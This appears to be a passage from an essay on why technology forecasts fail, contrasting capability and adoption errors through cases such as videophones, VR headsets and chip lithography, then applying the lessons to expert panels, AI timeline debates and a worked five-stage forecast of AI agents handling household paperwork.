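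Trend forecasts also need a fixed unit of measurement. Farmer and Lafond point out that a kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in every decade, while a television changes. Housework is much harder to measure than either. In 1984 nobody had a chart of the share of chores a robot could do, so there was no trend to extend. Developers of self-driving cars could measure the miles driven between human interventions, but that number depended on where they drove, and nobody knew how high it had to be before a car was safer than a person.

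Capability forecasts can fail as badly as adoption forecasts when the forecaster has no measured trend to extend. Joseph Bosworth expected shops to sell a domestic robot within six years, and 42 years later no company sells one that does the housework unaided. Having such a trend matters most, and capability forecasters have one more often.

### Errors that waiting doesn't correct

Adoption forecasters get dates wrong too, but they can also be wrong about how many people will ever want a product, what people will use it for, and whether people will welcome or resist it. A later date doesn't always fix the forecast, because if only 20 million people will ever want a product, it won't reach 100 million in any year. Goldman Sachs probably misjudged how many people would ever want headsets. AT&T expected video to improve ordinary telephone calls, but people mostly wanted it for meetings. Stigma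 hid the future popularity of online dating, and forecasters who looked only at the number of chatbot users would have missed the votes against data centres.

Early sales are a poor guide to the ceiling, as the two imaginary products with identical first years showed. Van den Bulte and Lilien found that, across twelve innovations, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent with each 10 percent rise in the number of adopters. At that rate, a forecaster who repeats the calculation after adoption has doubled will raise the estimate by about 40 percent.

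Van den Bulte and Lilien generated artificial sales from the Bass model itself, so they knew the true ceiling and the model was correct by construction. The estimates still drifted because the data contained too little information. In realistic conditions, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low and the estimated strength of imitation 30 percent too high. When they tried more flexible models on six innovations, the drift got worse.

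*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* later reported that the estimates can also drift in the opposite direction, depending on how skewed the adoption curve is. So a forecaster can't just add 20 percent to every estimate.

Analysts had often blamed this instability on their statistical methods, but the proof by Baek and colleagues implies that much of it is unavoidable. If N people will eventually adopt and k have done so, the squared relative error of an unbiased estimate of N is at least of the order of N²/k³. For a product with a million eventual adopters, ignoring constant factors, the typical error is at least about 30 times N after 1,000 people have adopted and about 3 percent of N after 100,000.

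A bias of 20 percent is much smaller than the errors of AT&T and Goldman Sachs, and usually in the opposite direction. Both companies based their forecasts on analogies and hopes, before there were useful sales figures to fit, and their forecasts were far too high. Forecasters who fit a curve to early sales tend to predict too little adoption, as they would have with online dating in 2009. The direction of an adoption error therefore depends partly on when in a product's life someone makes the forecast.

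Forecasters can also misjudge the speed of adoption even when they know exactly what customers want. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied the machines that print circuits onto computer chips. Between 1972 and 2009, manufacturers introduced ten new generations. Each could print finer detail than the machines then leading the market, and chipmakers always wanted finer detail. Yet some generations came to lead the market within a few years, and others never did.

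Adner and Kapoor explained the difference with two conditions. The first was whether a product's complements, the other things a customer needs to benefit from it, were ready. For these machines, the complements were the mask that carries the circuit pattern and the light-sensitive coating on the chip. The second was how much manufacturers and their suppliers could still improve the old machines.

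| Complements ready at launch? | Much room to improve the old machines? | New generations | Average time to dominate the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4 | 3 years |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 7 years |
| No | Yes | 3 | Over 11 years, and one never took off |
| No | No | 2 | Neither took off |

Machines that used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres, for example, first went on sale in 1988. They needed a new coating, which chemists took years to develop. The number of papers about the coating at the industry's main conference peaked in 1994, and sales took off as that number fell. Meanwhile, a new type of mask allowed the older machines to print details of 350 nanometres instead of 500. The 248-nanometre machines took 11 years to dominate the market.

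Chipmakers wanted the finer detail and could afford the machines throughout those 11 years, but they couldn't get the full benefit until the coating was good enough. In a consumer market, an observer might have mistaken the delay for a lack of interest. The error is best classed as one of capability, although the problem was in the coating rather than the machine that people were forecasting.

Ten cases from one industry is a small sample, and most products face less predictable customers. Even so, the industry's own forecasts were poor. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, that the industry's published plans gave new machines three to five years to reach the mainstream. The machines usually took twice as long, and many never reached it.

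### When forecasts change the outcome

Many forecasters want something from their audience. A founder, for example, may need to predict a huge market to raise money and hire engineers. Joly and Le Renard (2021) use the term "promise entrepreneurs" for people who use technological promises to win support and resources. Being wrong does them little harm because, as Kapoor complained, nobody keeps track of the big forecasts.

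Promoters exaggerate capability as well as adoption. Executives promised driverless cars by 2020, for example. So promoters' incentives alone can't explain why the two kinds of forecast fail differently. But outsiders can often test a capability claim early by asking for a demonstration under their own conditions. A claim about how many people will use a product in ten years is much harder to test before the money is spent.

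The sociologists of technology Frank Geels and Wim Smit collected old predictions about how computers and telecommunications would affect traffic and compared them with later events in *De invloed van de informatiemaatschappij op verkeer en vervoer* (1997). The forecasts Molnar and Clarke made about travel and commuting concern the same subject. In *Failed technology futures* (2000), Geels and Smit described seven features that point to common pitfalls and neglected issues in such forecasts. They also argued that the shift from sweeping promises to sober assessments is a normal part of how technologies develop, because expectations help shape that development.

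If they are right, early optimism is partly a way to get a project started. Sweeping claims attract support, then shrink as engineers and customers run into specific problems. Zuckerberg's public hopes for virtual reality followed this path between 2021 and 2026. That is a reason to discount a forecast more heavily when a technology is young and its promoters are still looking for money. But promoters' optimism can't explain the forecasts that were too low, such as the bets by OpenAI's employees.

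*Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)* (Anderson and Stoneman, 2009) summarises the main reasons for failure found by Geels and Smit and a later study. These included too much faith that technology determines how society changes, a poor understanding of social trends, and the assumption that change follows a straight line. The first reason fits the forecasters who inferred how people would live directly from what a device could do.

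Predictions can also come true because people act on them. Chipmakers and their suppliers have long used Moore's Law as a shared timetable. According to Adner and Kapoor, the industry's 1991 plan assumed that the 248-nanometre machines would reach their limit by 1996, printing details of 250 nanometres. When the next generation ran late, companies moved research money back to the older machines to stay on schedule, and by 2001 those machines could print details of 130 nanometres. The forecast of the older machines' limit was wrong partly because the industry worked to keep up with Moore's Law.

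A company can make a capability forecast come true through its own work more easily than an adoption forecast. AT&T's engineers built a working Picturephone, but customers decided whether to rent one. A company can subsidise early users until a product reaches critical mass, but it can't force them to keep using it.

Forecasts can also prompt reactions that make them wrong. If experts predict that driverless trucks will replace drivers, unions have a reason to demand a law that keeps a human in the cab, as the Teamsters did in California. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), lists a change in policy among six reasons why past statements about the future proved inaccurate, and suggests it may be the best way to be wrong. If a warning leads a government to prevent the harm, the forecaster will score badly even though the warning was useful. A scorer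 should therefore record whether a forecast assumed that laws and public opinion would stay the same.

### Objections to the distinction

Price and comfort depend on engineering, so separating them from capability may seem artificial. Farmer and Lafond use falling costs to measure technical progress, and a lighter headset is a technical improvement.

The objection about the border between the categories is right, but it would change at most two of the six classifications in the table. If price and comfort counted as capability, the videophone and virtual reality might move into that category, which already includes home robots and self-driving cars. Online dating and ChatGPT would stay where they are, because both were cheap or free and comfortable to use when people misjudged their appeal.

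Adoption sometimes changes without any change in the technology. Almost none of the jump in Zoom's use during the pandemic came from better software. In Granovetter's threshold model, nearly identical groups can end up with very different numbers of users. An engineer can't predict from a headset's weight how many evenings a week its owner will want to wear it.

Even professional buyers don't always choose the best-performing technology. In a typical capability that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied, only about 1.5 percent of the listed products came within 25 percent of the best performance. They suggest that a better component is often not worth the cost of redesigning and retesting a product. They counted catalogue entries, not sales, so this is only indirect evidence of what buyers chose. But it suggests that better performance doesn't always lead to wider use, even where fashion and embarrassment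 hardly matter.

Another objection is that when people seem to reject a technology, it has only arrived too early. High-definition television is a good example. In *The Innovator's Blind Spot*, Adner describes how Philips spent a fortune on it in the mid-1980s. Customers loved the picture, but the sets flopped because there were hardly any high-definition programmes to watch, and the format took decades to become standard. It would have been wrong to conclude in 1990 that people didn't care about sharper pictures.

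Without a deadline, though, nobody could show that this objection was false. It also ignores competition. Two of the failed chip-printing technologies, which used electron beams and X-rays, went on sale in the late 1970s, before their complements were ready. While engineers worked on the problems, a newer optical machine that could use the existing masks and coatings took the market. Chipmakers did eventually adopt light with a wavelength close to that of X-rays, around 2019, but in machines that work quite differently, which would have been little help to investors in the original X-ray machines.

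The need for a technology may also disappear. Van der Duin, Trott and Ortt warn in *Failed technology management* that a problem may have changed by the time the technology meant to solve it is ready. Businesses wanted the Picturephone to send documents, but by the time video calls were cheap, they had fax machines and email. A forecast can fairly be called "merely early" only if people later adopt much the same product for much the same purpose. High-definition television meets that condition, but the Picturephone meets it only in part, because video never displaced the ordinary telephone call.

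The hardest objection to answer is that we assign causes with hindsight. Once a product has failed, its flaws look obvious, but the same flaws might have seemed minor if it had succeeded. According to a Physics World review of his book *Invention and Innovation*, Vaclav Smil remarks that historians may object to the term "failed technology", since success often depends on social context.

Adner and Kapoor's study relies partly on hindsight. They judged how much room there was to improve the old machines by how much manufacturers later improved them, which nobody could have known when the new machine was launched. They also measured the trouble with complements partly from articles published up to five years after launch. The people they interviewed agreed about which bottlenecks had mattered, but by then they knew the outcome. Adner and Kapoor don't claim that their approach can accurately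 predict how long adoption will take, only that it should do better than looking at the new technology alone.

The best protection against hindsight is evidence recorded before the outcome was known. OpenAI's employees placed their bets before ChatGPT's launch, so nobody adjusted the guesses afterwards. Engelberger said in 1984 that a useful robot needed an arm, while the industry was still forecasting millions of sales. Waymo's permits and the start of its driverless tests are dated, so others can recalculate how much of the delay in San Francisco was technical. The verdict on the Picturephone depends more on memories such as Noll's and on what happened with free video calls 40 years later, so it would be the most likely of the six to change if AT&T's complete records of its early trials were found.

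## Forecasting how society will take up advanced AI

Few of the forecasters in the older cases agreed in advance on how to judge their forecasts. The US-based Forecasting Research Institute designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to avoid that problem. Since June 2025, the institute has surveyed the same people every month about what AI will be able to do and how widely others will use it.

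### What the panel expects by 2030

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. The organisers also survey members of the public and "superforecasters", who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most questions include the recent level of what is being forecast, and all explain how the organisers will decide the answer. Forecasters give a median, which they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below, and often 25th and 75th percentiles. More accurate forecasters earn more. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

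Only about one in fourteen of the experts on the organisers' lists took part. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the known characteristics of the people they had first set out to recruit, and the main results stayed the same. But experts who volunteer to forecast AI every month may differ from the others in ways that aren't recorded on any list.

| Question | Recent level | Median expert forecast for 2030 | Middle half of experts' medians | A typical expert's own 25th to 75th percentile |
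|---|---|---|---|---|
| US working hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 18% | 9–30% | 9–28% |
| US adults who use AI for companionship at least daily | 6% (July 2025) | 15% | 11–25% | 10–25% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% | 10–40% | 8–35% |

The last two columns are nearly the same. Across all the questions that allowed a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51 percent of the variation and each expert's own uncertainty for 49 percent. So even if we knew which expert to trust, about half the uncertainty would remain.

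The public expected less adoption than the experts did. Its median forecasts were 10 percent for working hours, 12 percent for ride-hailing, and 20 percent for daily companionship in 2040, compared with the experts' 30 percent for companionship. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected driverless cars to provide only 8 percent of ride-hailing trips by 2030.

The superforecasters' 8 percent and the experts' 20 percent forecasts for ride-hailing are only about 16 months apart if the share doubles every year. Dan Mayland makes that assumption in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He started from 0.27 percent in late 2024 and reached 17.3 percent after six doublings. Five doublings would give 8.6 percent.

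Mayland then imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. It might be too low if Tesla turned many existing cars into robotaxis at once. An accident followed by a regulatory backlash could make it too high, because a single year without growth would halve the result.

AI companionship has no comparable growth record, so panelists relied on analogies. One compared AI companions to Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Another compared them to therapy, estimated that about a quarter of adults use it, and expected AI companionship to level off at that share. The predicted peak depends on the choice of analogy, as it did for satellite television in the 1990s.

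### How the forecasts have done so far

Most of the panel's questions are still open, but Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, compared its forecasts with early results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The panel's forecasts for mathematics were far too low. The median expert expected the best AI model to score 75 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, but the best score had already reached 94 percent by September 2026.

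The experts also gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the mathematical Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, which its AI agents had found. But even a question about pure mathematics can depend on how quickly an institution acts. Under the panel's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, which can happen no sooner than two years after publication. Mayland had noticed this rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2 percent.

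The result on working hours is harder to interpret. The typical expert expected generative AI to assist 4 percent of working hours in 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7 percent. But the experts were forecasting a doubling from 2 percent, the starting level the institute had given them. The economists who produced that estimate later revised it to between 1.6 and 6.6 percent, with a midpoint of 4.1. Doubling 4.1 percent would have given a forecast of about 8 percent, which would have been too high instead of too low. The forecast of 18 percent for 2030 has the same flaw, since it is nine times the starting level panelists were given but only about four times the revised midpoint.

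The experts look too optimistic about robotaxis. Their median forecast was that driverless cars would provide 7.3 percent of ride-hailing trips in 2027. Waymo reported about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024 and now reports a little over half a million. If ride-hailing as a whole has hardly grown, the driverless share is near 1 percent and would have to rise about eightfold in a year to match the experts' median. It would have to rise only two- to threefold to match Mayland's forecast of 2.2 percent.

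Revenue again exceeded forecasts. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The Forecasting Research Institute has not yet published new answers to the three adoption questions in the table. The first question it repeated was about AI's overall impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the average among superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

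The same survey, run in April and May 2026, asked what length of software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. When the survey opened, the figure was 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model tested at 3.1 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute described a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. It asked experts what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that this scenario matched reality best. The average answer was 23 percent, a widely quoted result that the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23 percent of panelists will choose the scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that all of them will.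 Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the difference, and the institute revised the report. In a separate study, the institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a similar scenario a 14 percent chance.

### How fast will AI spread?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products. They argue that people and organisations limit the speed of the last step. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

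Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that Epic sold to hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the tool against their own hospital's records and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster change, starting inside AI companies. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks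 before 2028.

The panel's experts look far more cautious. Most expect artificial general intelligence this century, but their median date is 2050. The dates are not directly comparable, though. The panel's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's milestone depends on how one company would choose to staff its research.

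A company that automates its own research with AI doesn't have to persuade households, hospitals or school boards to adopt it. The company already pays for the computers, its staff are keen to use AI agents, and it can usually let those agents write code without asking a regulator. Of the obstacles that delayed robotaxis and videophones, only a lack of technical capability is certain to apply, though limited computing power or government intervention could also slow adoption.

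The usual measure of that capability is the time horizon, developed by the research group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported on 20 November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

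If that pace continued, models would manage a working month (167 hours) by about September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) about a year after that. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must be able to complete, at an 80 percent success rate, to replace human programmers. His estimate fell from three working years to one. Models reach that success rate only on much shorter tasks, so steady doubling would not meet even the lower requirement until after the autumn of 2028.

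A forecast of automated research in 2027 assumes that progress will accelerate further or that a shorter horizon is enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any would. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast earlier mainly because of this estimate.

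People who expect automated research to lead to rapid change in the rest of society must also assume either that very capable AI will remove the obstacles that slow organisations down, or that competition will force organisations to adopt it despite those obstacles. One panelist argued that powerful systems wouldn't "require too much hand-holding" and that companies that refused them would lose to companies that used them.

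Narayanan and Kapoor have to assume that the obstacles remain even when AI can help redesign the work, and that hospitals, courts and insurers still insist on human checks after AI becomes more reliable than people. One reason to expect this, given by another panelist, is that when one part of the economy speeds up, hidden bottlenecks elsewhere become more costly. In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached something like general human ability, so much of their dispute is about when that will happen.

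So far, AI capability has been closer to what the fast side expected, and the wider economy closer to what the slow side expected. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described a scenario in which AI research is automated by 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. That is still much faster than most people expected. Todd notes that, as most forecasters predicted, AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. But the fast side would also predict small economic effects in the months before AI research is automated, so this evidence can't settle the argument.

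### Where the older cases may mislead

Households had to buy a videophone or a headset before they could use it. AI usually comes in a phone, search engine or word processor that they already have. As one panelist put it, "you don't 'go to AI', your software already has AI." This removes most of the cost of trying AI, but it makes adoption harder to define. Murphy and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than half of Americans reported using AI products, although every week 99 percent used a product that contains AI, such as a navigation app. A forecaster should therefore name an action, such as asking a chatbot a question, instead of counting people who "use AI". Easy access doesn't guarantee frequent use, as the early years of free video calling showed.

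Employers can require their staff to use AI, which makes workers' own purchase intentions nearly irrelevant. Workplaces resemble armies more than consumer markets in this respect, because the person who chooses the equipment isn't the person who uses it. Managers can make everyone log in, but making them trust the answers is harder. The panel's forecasts suggest that installing AI at work will be harder than buying it. The typical expert expected 40 percent of panelists to say in 2030 that the difficulty of integrating AI into companies had significantly slowed adoption, and the same share to blame unreliability. The figures for regulation and cultural resistance were 30 to 35 percent.

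Because an AI agent carries out tasks by itself, the time people spend using it is a poor measure of how much it does for them. One panelist asked how to count a legal brief that used to take five hours and now takes 30 minutes with AI. If the lawyer spends the saved time on other work without AI, the brief's share of a 40-hour week falls from 12.5 percent to 1.25 percent. A survey of working hours would record the smaller figure, or nothing if the agent later needed no supervision.

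The technology may also change faster than habits or laws. VR headsets improved between 2016 and 2023 but remained recognisably the same product, so forecasters could learn something lasting about demand from their disappointing sales. If the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. People who refused an AI agent in 2025 because it made mistakes were judging a product that no longer exists, and they may not keep refusing. But people who refused because they wanted a human doctor probably haven't changed their minds.

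A legislature might take two years to pass a bill, and at this pace horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time. The delay could allow AI to spread before any rules exist. It could also lead a frightened government to impose a sudden ban, which a forecaster can't predict from past growth.

### Predicting ownership from people's impressions

Forecasters would need analogies less if they could predict adoption from a new product's qualities. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, tested this on 65 consumer technologies introduced between 2002 and 2018. In 2022 they asked 678 American adults which of the technologies their household owned. Participants also rated the technologies they recognised on qualities such as usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and whether other people encourage their use. The researchers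 surveyed ownership again three years later.

They then hid one technology at a time, fitted a statistical model to the other 64, and used it to predict how many people owned the hidden one. They repeated this with ratings from two language models.

| Information used | Average error in predicted ownership |
|---|---|
| Years on the market only | 14.4 percentage points |
| Years on the market and human ratings | 12.0 points |
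| Years on the market and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 points |
| Years on the market and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 points |

The ratings contain useful information. When Vartanova and colleagues gave each technology Opus's ratings for a different, randomly chosen technology, the average error rose to 14.8 points. Ease of use carried the most weight for all three sets of ratings.

But the ratings didn't help predict how ownership would change from 2022 to 2025. A forecast based on ownership in 2022 and years on the market was wrong by 2.56 points on average, and adding the ratings left the error between 2.55 and 2.61. Ownership of most of the products barely changed, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

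The language models' advantage is also suspect. The models rated the products in 2026, when it was common knowledge which ones had succeeded. A model whose training data shows that nearly everyone owns a product may rate it as easy to use for that reason. On social encouragement, the two models' ratings agreed with each other but hardly at all with people's ratings. Vartanova and colleagues suggest that the models answered as if the question were about how widespread a product was.

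To check for this problem, they compared older and newer versions of each model on 16 recent products. If knowledge of the outcome affected the ratings, the newer versions should have rated known successes higher and known failures lower. They found no such pattern, but they couldn't run this check on the original 65 products because even the older versions' training data included those outcomes.

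The predictions for new products show another weakness. Using Opus's ratings, the researchers predicted that 1.0 percent of their respondents would report a 1X NEO humanoid robot in their household in 2027. Using GPT-5.5's ratings, they predicted 0.4 percent. In a country with about 130 million households, that would mean roughly 600,000 to 1.3 million robots at $20,000 each, within about a year of the first deliveries. The main model leaves out ratings of value for money, partly because a new product may not have a price yet, and it doesn't account for how many robots the factory can build. It might still be useful for estimating a product's appeal if the forecaster accounts for price and supply separately.

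### One forecast in five stages

Suppose someone asks what share of American households' paperwork AI agents will do by the end of 2030. Paperwork here means forms such as tax returns, insurance claims and benefit applications, and an agent counts as doing a form if it completes and submits it without the person changing anything. The numbers below are invented to show the method. Each estimate is a share of what remains after the previous stage, and each range is meant to contain the true value 80% of the time.

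| Stage | Question | Estimate | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | How much of the paperwork can agents do as accurately as a careful person? | 80% (64–100%) | 80% (64–100%) |
| Affordable | How much of that belongs to households that can afford an agent? | 80% (64–100%) | 64% (47–88%) |
| Permitted | For how much of that will tax offices, banks and insurers accept an agent's work? | 60% (38–96%) | 38% (22–68%) |
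| Chosen | How much of that belongs to people who use an agent for paperwork at all? | 40% (20–80%) | 15% (6–38%) |
| Used deeply | How much of that do they hand over completely? | 30% (10–90%) | 4.6% (1.1–19%) |

After the first stage, the top of the range is about one and a half times the bottom. By the last it is 17 times the bottom. To combine the ranges, write each as a factor f above and below the estimate, such as 2 for a range from 20 to 80 percent around 40. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is

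e^√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … )

If the errors are independent, factors of 1.25, 1.25, 1.6, 2 and 3 combine to about 4.1. But they are probably not independent, because a more accurate agent is also more likely to be accepted by banks and customers. If every estimate were wrong in the same direction, the final range would run from 0.3 to 69 percent.

The stages also show where people disagree. If a forecaster is certain that agents will be able to do all of this paperwork and that everyone will be able to afford one, the final estimate rises only from 4.6 to 7.2 percent. To predict that agents will do half of it, the same forecaster would have to put each of the other three stages at about 80 percent. Someone who expects slow adoption can therefore accept that agents will be fully capable and still forecast a low figure.

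They can also help decide what to research. With these numbers, exact answers to the first two questions would hardly narrow the final range, which would still run from 1.2 to 18 percent. Knowing exactly how much of their paperwork people would hand over would narrow it to between 1.9 and 11 percent. This result depends on the invented ranges, and for a less mature technology, such as a household robot, the first stage might matter most.

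Each stage needs something observable that would lead the forecaster to revise it:

- **Capable:** Let agents fill in several hundred real households' forms without help and have accountants check them. METR's 50 percent horizon is a poor guide here, since nobody wants a tax return that is right half the time.
- **Affordable:** Watch whether phone makers include a paperwork agent at no extra charge, and what companies charge when a person has to step in.
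- **Permitted:** Look for published rules on whether an agent may sign in and submit forms for a customer, and on who pays for its mistakes. A wider ban could also matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.
- **Chosen:** Count how many people turn the agent on when a company offers it, and how many still use it six months later.
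- **Used deeply:** Measure the share of forms that adopters let the agent submit unchanged. The quarterly survey that Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) describe in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* could be a model, but it would need a question about finished tasks as well as hours.

The forecaster should write down the starting level for each observable, with its source and date, and recheck it before every update. Both the AI Digest survey and the expert panel gave their forecasters starting figures that turned out to be too low. Asking different people about different stages also helps, since an engineer may know how accurate the agents will be, but an insurer is more likely to know who will cover their mistakes.
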